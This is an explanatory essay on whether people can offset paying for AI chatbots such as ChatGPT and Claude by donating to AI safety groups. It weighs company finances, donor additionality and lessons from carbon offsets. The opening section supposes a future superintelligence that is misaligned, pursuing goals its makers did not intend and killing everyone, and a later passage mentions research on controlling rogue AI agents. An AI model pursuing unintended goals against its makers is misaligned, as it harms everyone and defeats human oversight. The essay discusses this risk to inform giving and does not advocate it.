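# Offsetting AI Subscription Spending with Donations to AI Safety Work

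## The proposal to offset an AI subscription

Offsetting an AI subscription means paying for an AI model and also donating to AI safety work to make up for whatever harm the payment does. The idea appeals to people who find chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude useful enough to pay for, often at about $20 a month, but who think the companies selling them are putting everyone in danger.

Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, sell subscriptions to chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. These chatbots run on large language models (LLMs). *How Much Does It Cost to Offset an LLM Subscription?* (Dickens, 2025) describes the fear that subscription revenue helps these companies build stronger systems and eventually a superintelligent one, far more capable than any human. That system would have a good chance of being misaligned, meaning that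 it pursues goals its makers did not intend, and of killing everyone. On this account, a subscription makes this outcome arrive slightly sooner.

Nobody yet knows how to make such a system safe, and acceleration leaves less time to find out because companies build more powerful AI sooner. This worry is shared well beyond a few forum writers, including by employees of AI companies who signed an open letter in 2026 asking the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The programmer Willison (2026) attributed their concern to intense competition between companies combined with AI that now speeds up AI research, and noted that Anthropic produces 80% of its code with its own coding tool. Many subscribers believe none of this, and so have no reason to offset their subscriptions.

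AI safety work is technical research, policy work and advocacy meant to lower the chance of a catastrophe from advanced AI. Nonprofits do much of it. According to *Help us mitigate AI risks*, the donation page of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), donations go to research on removing dangerous behaviours from AI systems, bringing more experts into the field, and advising governments. Other groups have narrower aims. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) works on regulation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Clark, in *Import AI 421*, describes a paper by its researchers on the technical tools governments would need to slow or stop AI progress. Redwood Research investigated rogue AI agents at OpenAI. According to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, it runs on a $36 million grant and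 its backer is Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder. Someone who offsets a $20 subscription adds a very small sum to a field that already has some very large donors.

### Carbon and meat offsets

The idea of an offset comes from pollution control. Amendments to the US Clean Air Act in 1977 let a factory raise its emissions if it paid another company to cut emissions of the same pollutant by more. Carbon offsets apply this idea to greenhouse gases. The buyer goes on emitting and pays for a project elsewhere that avoids emissions or takes gas out of the air, such as a wind farm or a tree plantation. Offsets are traded as carbon credits, each representing one metric ton of carbon dioxide or an equivalent amount of another gas. An offset works only if the world ends up at least as well off as it would have been if the buyer had emitted less. This requires additionality, which means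 that the project's benefit would not have happened without the offset payment. For example, paying a landowner to protect a forest that nobody was going to cut down does not offset any emissions.

Some people already buy carbon offsets for their use of AI. The service advertised in *Company wants to do the carbon footprint offset thing* estimates the electricity and water a customer's chatbot use consumes and the carbon dioxide it emits, then charges a monthly fee to fund carbon removal, watershed restoration and cleaner power grids. This addresses the data centre's environmental footprint but not the acceleration of AI development.

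A meat offset is a donation to an animal charity by someone who continues to eat meat. Buying meat adds to the demand for farmed animals, and the donor hopes the charity will prevent at least as much suffering as their purchases cause, for example by campaigning against factory farming or persuading other people to eat less meat. Meat offsets are less exact than carbon offsets, because no registry issues credits for them and the animals that benefit are not the ones the donor eats. An AI offset is at least as inexact, since nobody certifies how much a $100 donation to MIRI reduces the danger from AI.

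*How much donations are needed to neutralise the annual x-risk footprint* applies the carbon term "footprint" to existential risk, or x-risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future. It estimates the average person's yearly share of that risk, starting from the philosopher Toby Ord's guess of a one-in-six chance of such a disaster over a century, or about 0.18% a year. Divided among 7.87 billion people, that is roughly 0.2 in a trillion each. The post assumes that a billion dollars given to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work to reduce such risks, lowers the risk by about 0.02 percentage points, so one dollar cancels one person's yearly share. This calculation is much cruder than offsetting a subscription. It covers existential risk from every source and assigns AI engineers and subsistence farmers the same share, whereas a subscription offset tries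 to trace the effects of one payment.

### How the idea arose

Some people who worry about AI are uneasy about using chatbots at all, and a donation is only one way of dealing with that unease. The question has come up more than once on LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early debate about AI risk. *How should one feel morally about using chatbots* imagines that a man has killed your family, got away with it, and now runs the best restaurant in town. Eating there would do no further harm, but most people still would not go. *How can I use AI without increasing AI risk* describes a similar revulsion but argues that if only the worried people hold back, influence passes to those who don't worry. Replies to that question suggested using free or open models, or putting off payment for as long as possible.

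Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on reducing AI risk, chose to pay for ChatGPT Plus and also donate to AI safety work. On 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, he pledged $240 each to GovAI and MIRI in *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions* (Ladish, 2023), matching the $480 he expected to spend on the subscription over two years. He published the pledge on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that studies how to do the most good with limited money and time, and then on LessWrong, whose readers he most wanted to reach.

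Ladish made a modest case for the offset, which seemed to him much better than adding to a harm and doing nothing, as people usually do. He also valued paying attention to the harm, because he thought a lot of harm comes from people who lose track of how their actions affect others. And he hoped that a public and slightly costly commitment might help people coordinate. He acknowledged an objection common among effective altruists, that a person with a fixed budget for doing good should spend all of it where it does the most good, whether or not that is the area where they cause harm. He thought this was a decent point but kept his offset anyway.

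He was firmer in advising people who worry about AI not to give up paid chatbots, even if they made no offset. After a few months with ChatGPT and Claude, he had found them very useful for research. He thought it would be bad for the world if conscientious people put themselves at a disadvantage by refusing to use them, especially people working on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals we intend) and AI policy. He also called OpenAI's behaviour reckless, and wanted to acknowledge that paying it $20 a month gave it some support, though little compared with the hundreds of millions it was spending on new models. He said that good alignment research, or policy work that gains time, matters much more than offsetting.

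One commenter, TheoC, doubted that such offsets help much and was sure that donating a dollar for each dollar spent was too little. Neel Nanda answered that one subscriber's effect is negligible and that keeping a ledger of minor harms causes more stress than it is worth. Peter Hartree said that if Ladish's time was worth $500 an hour, the sums hardly justified the time spent thinking about them. David Reinstein said that the thinking was for other people's benefit too. Hartree has a point, since the whole two-year pledge comes to less than $500. But every subscriber who shares Ladish's fears faces the same question, and one person working through it in public could spare the others the trouble.

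The proposal came up again in May 2024, in reply to a call for a boycott. OpenAI had just lost several safety researchers and dissolved its team studying how to control superintelligent AI. In response, adekcz (2024) gave up ChatGPT and wrote *Cancelling GPT subscription* to urge others to do the same. A commenter on the post thought it more sensible to ask users to fund promising safety work, because so much less money goes to safety than to building more capable AI. The commenter suggested that users add the price of the offset to the price of the subscription, and buy the tool only if it is worth the total. Used this way, the offset works like a pollution tax, charging the buyer for a harm that the seller's price doesn't include.

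In an October 2025 post, Dickens set aside whether offsetting is ethical and built a rough model of what it would cost. The model gave an average of 87 cents in donations for each dollar spent on a subscription. He had donated a lot to AI safety the year before, but not as an offset. After writing the post, he decided to donate an additional $240 a year to match his spending on Claude, though he remained undecided on whether offsetting makes sense.

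No new pledge of this kind seems to have followed in 2026. People uneasy about paying mostly turned to a boycott, for different reasons. According to Euronews' *Cancel ChatGPT AI boycott surges after OpenAI Pentagon military deal* (2026), the QuitGPT campaign attacked OpenAI for letting the US military use its technology for any lawful purpose, and told users to switch to privacy-minded and open-source services or to rivals including Gemini and Claude. Switching to Gemini or Claude makes little sense for someone worried about acceleration, because the money still goes to a frontier AI company.

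A few people have suggested building the offset into the product. *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT* (Laing, 2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shares the historian Rutger Bregman's call for a ChatGPT boycott. In the comments, Ebenezer Dukakis imagined a nonprofit chatbot that runs on openly available models and gives its surplus to alignment research. In *Jacob Watts's quick takes*, Watts similarly wanted to pay a safety organisation $15 to $25 a month to host an open model. One reply to Watts proposed a checkbox that would let subscribers direct all the revenue from their subscriptions to the AI company's own safety research. The checkbox looks like the weakest of these schemes, because it would change nothing if the company was going to spend that money on safety anyway. Carbon markets have the same problem, known as additionality.

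### The argument in five premises

Neither Ladish nor Dickens sets out the reasoning in full, and neither commits himself to all of it. Written out, it has five premises:

1. Paying a frontier AI company slightly speeds up dangerous AI development.
2. Donating to AI safety work reduces the same danger.
3. Some amount of donation makes the reduction at least equal to the increase.
4. A purchase paired with that donation is no worse than not buying.
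5. The buyer has good reason to choose this pairing over the alternatives.

"Danger" here means expected harm, which is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. Suppose each dollar paid to the company adds *h* of expected harm and each dollar donated removes *b*. Someone who spends *s* on the subscription and donates *d* fully offsets the added harm when *d* × *b* is at least *s* × *h*, which means *d*/*s* must be at least *h*/*b*. The offset ratio, *d*/*s*, is the number of dollars donated per dollar spent on AI. Ladish and Dickens both chose a ratio of 1, which is enough only if a donated dollar removes at least as much expected harm as a subscription dollar adds.

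The formula also shows that premise 3 is less demanding than it looks. If donations do any good at all, and keep doing it at a steady rate as the sum grows, some amount is large enough. But nobody has measured *h* or *b*, and that amount might be more than any subscriber would pay.

If premise 1 is false, because one more subscription makes no difference to how fast a company builds, then the buyer owes no offset and can keep the tool without guilt. The buyer is much worse off if premise 2 is false, having paid for both the subscription and the donation without reducing the harm.

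Even if the sums balance, the argument needs premise 4, the moral claim that the purchase is no worse than not buying if the total danger is no higher. The commenter who proposed offsetting in 2024 accepted that claim, holding that a large enough donation reverses the effect of the payment "without moral complication". adekcz disagreed, replying that eating meat and donating to save more animals may work out arithmetically, but a slightly broader conception of ethics would discourage thinking that way. Ladish hardly needs premise 4, since he would let worried people subscribe with no offset, and Dickens leaves it open.

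Premise 5 adds a comparison that the first four leave out. Instead of buying and donating, a person could simply not buy, or could cancel the subscription and donate anyway. If premises 1 and 2 are true, cancelling and donating reduces the danger more than buying and donating, so the case for doing both depends on how much the buyer benefits from the tool. The benefit could be large for an alignment researcher who works faster with it, as Ladish had in mind, but it is harder to see for someone who mostly uses it to plan holidays.

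## What a subscription payment adds to AI development

Premise 1 is that paying a frontier AI company slightly speeds up dangerous AI development. A $20 subscription could do this in two ways. The company can spend whatever is left after serving the subscriber on research and computing, and its growing revenue can attract more investment. Both effects are easier to check now than when Ladish and Dickens made their offsets, because OpenAI's accounts leaked in June 2026 and Anthropic published its own before selling shares to the public in November.

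### What is left after serving the subscriber

Every chatbot reply uses computing power that the company pays for. OpenAI's cost of revenue, roughly the direct cost of serving its customers, was $7.5 billion in 2025, according to the technology site TechSpot. *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (Tolomia, 2026) puts revenue for that year at $13.07 billion. Serving customers therefore took about 57 cents of each dollar, leaving about $8.50 of an average $20 payment. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic took in $4.5 billion in 2025 and spent $2.7 billion of it running its models for customers, which would leave $8 of a $20 payment.

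In 2025, OpenAI had about $5.6 billion left over from all its customers, far less than the $19.18 billion it spent on research and development. That was also slightly less than the $5.73 billion it spent on sales and marketing. In 2024, research and development cost $7.81 billion, more than twice OpenAI's revenue of $3.7 billion, according to Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Investors covered the gap. The subscriber's $8.50 still helps OpenAI by reducing the amount it has to raise elsewhere.

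### Light and heavy users

The $8.50 is an average over all customers, and subscribers' usage varies enormously. A flat-rate plan costs the same however much someone uses it, up to a weekly limit. In June 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis bought every paid plan from OpenAI and Anthropic and ran long coding tasks on each until it hit the limit. According to Tom's Guide's *The math doesn't work*, the top $200 ChatGPT plan allowed about $14,000 of use a month and the top Claude plan nearly $8,000, valued at the prices the companies charge developers who pay by the amount of text processed.

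Those are retail prices, well above what the computing costs the companies. To estimate that cost, SemiAnalysis assumed that both companies have a 75% gross margin on sales to developers, according to a post quoted by the news aggregator PulseAugur. TechSpot reported that, by SemiAnalysis's estimate, OpenAI starts to lose money on ChatGPT Plus when someone uses more than 11.4% of the allowance, and Anthropic breaks even on Claude Pro at around 20%. Both plans cost $20 a month, so by the same estimate a full month's allowance costs OpenAI about $175 to provide and Anthropic about $100.

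Take a light user who plans trips and drafts emails, using 5% of the allowance, and a programmer who keeps a coding agent busy and uses half of it:

| Plan and user | Monthly payment | Estimated cost of serving | Left for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Plus, light | $20 | $9 | $11 |
| ChatGPT Plus, heavy | $20 | $88 | −$68 |
| Claude Pro, light | $20 | $5 | $15 |
| Claude Pro, heavy | $20 | $50 | −$30 |

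A light user gets less from the tool but gives the company more money to spend on research than a programmer whose usage costs the company several times their subscription fee.

The size of the loss depends heavily on the assumed margin. With a margin of 50% instead of 75%, every cost in the table doubles, and the light ChatGPT user leaves only about $2. Both companies' overall gross margins in 2025 were around 40%, so 75% may be too high, although the overall figures include the subscriptions that lose money. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Code subscription may consume up to $5,000 in compute* cites an unnamed person who had seen analyses of Anthropic's spending and put the computing available on a $200 plan at about $5,000 a month, while SemiAnalysis's method gives about $2,000 for the top Claude plan. The two estimates may be measuring different things, and as The Decoder points out,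 outsiders don't know what Anthropic pays to run its own models. SemiAnalysis's test is the best evidence on the subsidy because it measured how much use each plan allows, but SemiAnalysis had to guess what that use costs.

According to Tom's Guide, most subscribers stay well below the break-even point, so the companies can afford the heavy users. The companies have also begun to limit their losses on heavy use. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic announces ‘programmatic credit pool’ as agentic tool use rises* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved the use of outside AI agents, programs that work through long tasks on their own, from its flat-rate allowance to separate monthly credits that start at $20. When the credits run out, subscribers must pay extra or stop using the agents.

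### How revenue brings in capital

Revenue has grown so fast in 2026 that the 2025 accounts already look dated. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. It spent about $2.09 for each dollar from customers. The adjusted loss leaves out another $2.6 billion of stock-based pay, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

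Anthropic came much closer to covering its costs with revenue. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported revenue of $17 billion and operating expenses of $17.5 billion, including about $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Excluding those charges and stock-based pay, the company made a profit. Most of its reported $23.3 billion net loss was an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares.

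| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth from the second quarter | almost 50% | about 47% |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |
| Adjusted operating result | −$10.9 billion | about $2.5 billion |

The revenue figures aren't fully comparable, because Anthropic counts all sales through its cloud partners while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of those sales. But the difference in margins affects where a subscriber's money goes. Anthropic's customers now cover its day-to-day costs, including most of its current research, so a light user's surplus directly helps pay for that research. OpenAI still depends on investors for about half of what it spends, so a subscription there matters partly because it affects investors' confidence.

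When OpenAI discussed its results with investors on 10 November, it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, about 25 times its annualised revenue, and had recently completed the first $11 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). A higher valuation lets a company raise the same cash by selling a smaller stake, or raise more by selling the same stake. Anthropic's growth came before an even larger share sale, a record $81.3 billion according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Chat subscribers were only partly responsible for that growth, as MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) attributed most of Anthropic's revenue to customers who pay by use and a smaller fraction to subscriptions.

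A subscriber who costs a company more than they pay probably still helps it raise money, up to a point. The heavy ChatGPT user in the example adds $20 a month to revenue and one to the number of paying customers, but the $68 loss lowers the margin. Investors have valued OpenAI at over a trillion dollars with a margin of −109%, so they are betting on growth and on lower costs later. That bet has some support, since SemiAnalysis expects that companies will eventually be able to serve models as good as Claude Opus 4.8, a strong model from earlier in 2026, at a profit for around $20 a month. A subscriber who loses the company money today may also form a habit and pay a higher price later.

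Anthropic probably thought its very heaviest users cost more than they were worth, since it otherwise had little reason to move their agents to metered credits. I would not rely on using up the whole allowance to slow AI development, even though these users take up computing power that the company could use for training.

When Anthropic ran short of computing, it bought more. The research firm Sacra reports that Anthropic bought $5 billion of expensive short-term computing in the third quarter. High demand also gives any company a reason to build more data centres.

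### Whether extra money speeds anything up

More capital speeds up AI development only if a shortage of money is holding the company back, and there is good evidence that it isn't, at least at Anthropic. Epoch AI examined how Anthropic finances its computing and concluded that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth, because large institutions will lend against the company's promise of long-term payments when suppliers such as Google and Broadcom take on part of the risk. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that, before the share sale, the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it on hand. Losing one customer therefore won't lead Anthropic to cancel a training run.

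But the lenders are relying on future customers. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within 12 months. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year. Nobody would lend this much to a company without fast-growing sales. Revenue as a whole therefore speeds up AI development a great deal, even if one more $20 payment does very little.

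### The objection that one payment makes no difference

OpenAI has more than 100 million paying users, and consumers bring in about half of its revenue, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). OpenAI spent about $2,600 a second in the third quarter, so a year's subscription pays for less than a tenth of a second of that spending. It is hard to believe that such a small contribution will cause anyone's death.

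Philosophers have had the same argument about carbon. *Carbon Offsets and Shifting Harms* (Elson, 2024) quotes Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's claim that if he gives up a Sunday drive for fun, "there is no individual who will be helped in the least". Climate change comes from billions of such acts, and on his view no single one causes any harm. John Broome calls this "individual denialism". But the atmosphere is chaotic, so the gas from one drive can change when and where storms form, and may cause a tornado. The drive could also prevent a tornado, but because warming makes such storms more frequent, it is slightly more likely to add one, so its expected harm is tiny but greater than zero.

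Neither philosopher was writing about AI, but Broome's reasoning partly applies to it. Suppose a company orders $1 billion of chips each time its annual revenue passes another $1 billion mark. A subscriber who pays $240 a year almost certainly changes nothing, but there is a 240-in-a-billion chance that their payment triggers an order. On average, the payment adds $240 of chips, the same as if every dollar were spent on computing. So the fact that companies make decisions in large steps is no reason to treat a small payment as having no effect.

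The comparison with carbon fails because exhaust gas enters the atmosphere whatever anyone decides, whereas a subscription affects AI development only through the decisions of managers and investors. If they would have ordered the chips anyway, using savings or loans, reaching the revenue threshold changes nothing. The more spare money a company has, the further the expected effect falls below $240 of chips.

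Even a heavily discounted effect could matter if the danger is as great as worried subscribers fear. Suppose, for illustration, that bringing dangerous AI forward by a year raises the chance that it kills everyone by one percentage point. With about eight billion people alive, a year of acceleration would cause 80 million expected deaths, or about 2.5 for each second. If a year's subscription brought the danger forward by the full tenth of a second, it would cause about a quarter of an expected death. That estimate is far too high, because most of the payment goes on serving the subscriber, rival companies would build much the same systems anyway, and money isn't the main constraint. If those discounts leave a thousandth of the effect, the subscription has about a one in 4,000 chance of causing one death. If they leave a millionth, the chance is about one in four million, and most people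 accept risks that small without thinking about them.

Nobody knows which discount is right, so the objection doesn't refute premise 1, but it leaves the size of the harm uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Elson also points out that even if a drive has some expected harm, we still need a plausible moral principle that forbids causing such a small harm. He describes a view on which adding too much to a shared problem is wrong even when the addition itself harms nobody. A subscriber could take this view of helping to fund a reckless industry, but that would be a reason to avoid taking part, not evidence that the payment speeds up AI development.

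Premise 1 is probably true for a light user, though the effect is very small. It is much less certain for someone who uses most of a flat-rate allowance, because the company loses money on them and gains only whatever having them as a customer is worth to investors.

### Could paying make AI safer?

Some people think the payment might reduce the danger instead. One argument is that a company with a profitable product has less reason to take risks than one that depends on investors' money, because it has a business to protect and doesn't need to stake everything on the next model to keep its investors happy.

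The evidence so far is against this argument. OpenAI's revenue more than tripled between 2024 and 2025, and its research and development spending rose from $7.81 billion to $19.18 billion. That spending fell from about $2.11 to $1.47 per dollar of revenue, as the argument would predict, but the speed of development depends on the total. Revenue may not have caused the increase, since OpenAI might have raised the money anyway. Competition is a better reason to doubt the argument. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz attributed to a period when its models compared poorly with its rivals'. When customers leave as soon as another company has a better model, a company that depends on their money has a strong reason to develop models quickly.

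The other argument is that funding a more careful company is good because, if it leads the field, it will make safer choices than its rivals would. Anthropic is the usual candidate. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must weigh the interests of people its conduct affects as well as its shareholders' profits. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of its board. Anthropic has also given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that promotes AI safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic wants governments to have the power to slow or block the release of AI models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe (Anthropic, 2026).

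These differences are real, but the same documents give reasons for caution. The $40 million equals about nine hours of Anthropic's spending on computing in the third quarter. The founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, and on Mowshowitz's reading, they and the employees together can overrule the trust. He also found that the company won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does, and that its core plan is "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. People whose main fear is acceleration are afraid of something close to this plan. Dickens pays for Claude but chose to match the cost with a donation, which suggests he isn't confident that paying Anthropic makes the world safer.

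The argument for paying a more careful AI company is stronger for someone who already pays its rival. Moving $20 a month from ChatGPT to Claude leaves the industry's total revenue unchanged and shifts some of it to a company that may behave better. A new subscriber to Claude who paid for no AI service before adds to that total, and has to believe that the benefit of Anthropic's influence on the AI race outweighs the harm of speeding it up.

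## What a donation to AI safety work can cancel

Premise 2 is that donating to AI safety work reduces the danger that a subscription adds. Nobody has checked this for AI, but researchers have spent years checking whether carbon offsets deliver the emissions cuts that buyers pay for. Most offsets don't, and a donation meant to make up for a ChatGPT subscription could fail for the same reasons.

### How carbon offsets have done

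No single body sets the rules for carbon offsets, but most standards have roughly the same requirements. The most important is additionality, because an offset without it achieves nothing. Gerstell (2024), in *Keeping Offsets Honest*, explains that additionality requires the sale of credits to play a "make or break" role in the decision to go ahead with a project. A lumber company in Tennessee failed this test. It sold Chevron 20,000 credits for not logging its land, after it had already sold the state government a legal promise not to log it.

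Permanence means that the benefit lasts. Carbon dioxide can stay in the atmosphere for thousands of years, though many programmes count 100 years as permanent. Even 100 years is hard to guarantee. California set aside extra forest to cover a century of wildfire losses, but 95% of it had burned by the summer of 2022, according to Gerstell.

Leakage means that the harm moves somewhere else. Baras, in *Carbon Offsetting*, points out that protecting one forest doesn't reduce the demand for wood, so loggers may cut down another. Measuring the benefit also requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the project. Developers can only estimate the latter, and they earn more credits if they exaggerate the benefit.

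Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects. Each study compared the projects with an estimate of what would have happened without them, based on, for example, similar land outside the project or households that never received a new stove. The studies covered 972 million credits, about a fifth of all those issued. About 812 million of these probably represented no real cut in emissions, leaving about one in six that represented a real cut.

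| Type of project | Share of credits backed by real cuts |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, an industrial waste gas | 68% |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF6, another industrial gas | 16% |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind farms in China | None detected |
| Changing how US forests are managed | None detected |

The Chinese wind farms that sold credits looked no less profitable than those that didn't, so they would probably have gone ahead anyway. American landowners who joined the forest scheme had often been logging less than average for decades, and received credits for continuing to do so. In a trial in India, researchers gave 96 of 187 households a more efficient stove. Those households didn't use measurably less wood, perhaps because 40% of them kept using the old stove too, or because they cooked larger meals.

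More recent work on forests is slightly more favorable. Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, pooled six independent evaluations of 44 projects meant to prevent deforestation. Thirty-six of the projects lost less forest than similar areas elsewhere. But together the projects had claimed 10.7 times as much protection as the evaluations supported, partly because developers compared their forests with areas that were easier to reach and more heavily cleared. According to the Smith School of Enterprise and the Environment's *Carbon offsets have failed for 25 years* (2025), a review of 25 years of evidence described the problems of offsetting as "intractable" and recommended phasing out most credits.

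Probst and Egli (2026) trace part of the problem with carbon credits to incentives in *Fixing carbon credits requires a new financing model*: buyer and seller both gain from overstating what a credit achieves. These researchers were not writing about AI, but an AI offset has the same weakness, because the charity wants the donation and the subscriber wants to keep using the chatbot with a clear conscience.

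### Whether a small gift adds anything

Additionality depends first on whether the donor would have given the money anyway. Someone who already gives $1,000 a year to AI safety and relabels $240 of it as an offset is not giving any more than before. Only money beyond the usual $1,000 counts as an offset.

How much a donation can cancel also depends on who else is giving, and the field has far more money than it did when Ladish made his pledge. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its commitments to technical safety, security and building up the field at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, and its figures add up to about $1.85 billion expected for 2026, up from about $566 million in 2025. Many of those figures are best guesses,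 and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. By these figures, a $240 gift is roughly one eight-millionth of the 2026 total.

A small gift to a field with large funders can replace money they would have given. Suppose a group needs $2 million and Coefficient Giving intends to cover whatever other donors don't. If a subscriber gives $240, Coefficient Giving gives $240 less, and the group does what it would have done anyway. The gift's effect is then whatever Coefficient Giving does with the $240 it saved.

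A donation might achieve nothing for some time. In a 2026 recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a grantmaker wrote that when their organisation hires one person too few, millions of dollars usually sit in an account for another year. In that case, the subscriber has only added a little to money that nobody has time to spend. A donation that replaces another funder's money isn't always wasted, though. Explaining one of his larger donations, Dickens said he didn't mind if it replaced money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly funds work on AI risk, because he generally liked that fund's grants.

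The shortage of grantmakers also leaves gaps that a small donor can fill. A commenter on the recruitment post, who sometimes advises the Survival and Flourishing Fund, named five groups that he thought could each use another $10 million well. The grantmaker gave several reasons why a good group might still be short of money. It may want to depend less on Coefficient Giving, or its best remaining projects may fall just below the funder's bar. It may also have outgrown a recent grant or be waiting for review. A direct donor doesn't have to wait for that review. But another commenter noted that almost all of the five groups already had money from Coefficient Giving, so a gift to them might still replace some of that money later.

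The two groups Ladish chose show how much this varies. MIRI's staff told Ladish in 2023 that MIRI was not very short of money, though it could use more. Its need is even smaller now. It expected to end 2025 with $10 million in reserve, before counting its fundraiser, and to spend about $8 million in 2026. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), the fundraiser raised $3.4 million of its $6 million goal. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million to complete the goal, and Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's main funders, gave $10 million.

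MIRI's reserves have roughly tripled and now cover about three years of spending, above its target of at least two. The anonymous gift also looks like a case of replacement. The donor offered it to fill the gap that smaller donors had left, so another $240 from a subscriber in December might only have made the gift $240 smaller.

GovAI was shorter of money than MIRI. It replied to Ladish's post that a lack of funding would probably prevent some hires, and that it hadn't yet secured enough to continue its existing work for the next couple of years. Ladish had guessed, without asking, that GovAI was about as financially comfortable as MIRI. His $240 to GovAI was therefore much more likely to add something than he had assumed. That was in 2023, so a donor today would have to ask again.

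Other groups have published their funding needs. The research group Forethought budgeted $4.1 million for 2026 in its *2025 Fundraiser*, or $5.1 million if it could raise enough to expand. The Center on Long-Term Risk asked for $400,000 in its *Annual review and fundraiser 2025*. Larger funders may have met these needs since.

The best evidence that some AI safety work is still short of money comes from very small projects. Manifund reports that a new programme, grantmaking.ai, received 581 applications for $1 million in 2026. Its reviewers endorsed 91, but it could fund only 33, at about $30,000 each. Some of the others may have found money elsewhere, but $240 seems more likely to make a difference to projects like these than to a group with $25 million in the bank.

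Giving to such projects takes some effort. Coefficient Giving is looking for partners who give more than $250,000 a year, and Longview Philanthropy's private funds start at $100,000. Subscribers can give to individual projects through Manifund's website, or to the Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026 but had not published any grants by November. *Regranting in 2026*, a post in favour of having more grantmakers, argues that many newcomers' first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional's last $100,000, because the newcomers know about projects the professional has never heard of. That may be true of people who work in the field. A subscriber who knows nobody in the field would probably do better to give to a fund or ask someone with contacts there.

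### Technical research

Technical research aims to get more safety work done before dangerous systems arrive, so that losing a little time matters less. It doesn't slow AI development itself. Redwood Research, for example, studies AI control, which means keeping a model from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned. A method that works could protect people from every company's models, so the benefit could be far larger than one subscriber's share of the harm.

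Large funders have also put some of their biggest grants into alignment research. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and its grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood. FAR.AI had over $30 million in commitments from several funders, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, which suggests that many of these groups need staff more than another $20 a month. Dickens also objected in 2024 that alignment research was unlikely to succeed in time.

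Safety research can also speed up AI development by making models more useful. The best-known example is training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers concerned about safety helped develop this method to get AI to do what people want, and OpenAI later used it to turn a program that continued text into ChatGPT. The method made models better behaved but also much easier to sell. The efficient stoves in India, which were meant to make cooking less harmful, may have caused the same problem on a smaller scale by encouraging households to cook larger meals.

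More directly, part of a donation meant to offset a payment to OpenAI or Anthropic can end up with those companies. Safety researchers need AI models to study, and the fees for using them are a normal research cost. Coefficient Giving encourages the groups it supports to plan larger budgets for computing. It also once made a grant to OpenAI, which a commenter on the recruitment post said "looks fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight".

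Research on containing or testing dangerous models seems less likely to speed up development than research on making models more obedient. But companies decide whether to release models partly based on such tests, so this difference is uncertain.

### Policy work

Policy work tries to change the rules for every company at once. Jaan Tallinn, who founded the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant programme with his own money, wants speed limits on AI development, certified data centres, liability laws and off-switches. A law that held back the most dangerous projects by even a day would outweigh a very large number of subscriptions. Any one donor is very unlikely to be the reason it passes, but a $20 donation has a small expected effect on legislation, by the same reasoning that a $20 payment has a small expected effect on chip orders.

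Leakage is a serious problem for policy work. If one country slows its companies down, customers, researchers and investment may move to companies abroad, much as loggers move to an unprotected forest. They are unlikely to all move, since most leading companies are American and building a rival takes chips, expertise and time. International agreements could reduce leakage further, and some funders concentrate on them. The Astralis Foundation, for instance, supports cooperation on AI safety in Asia, including China.

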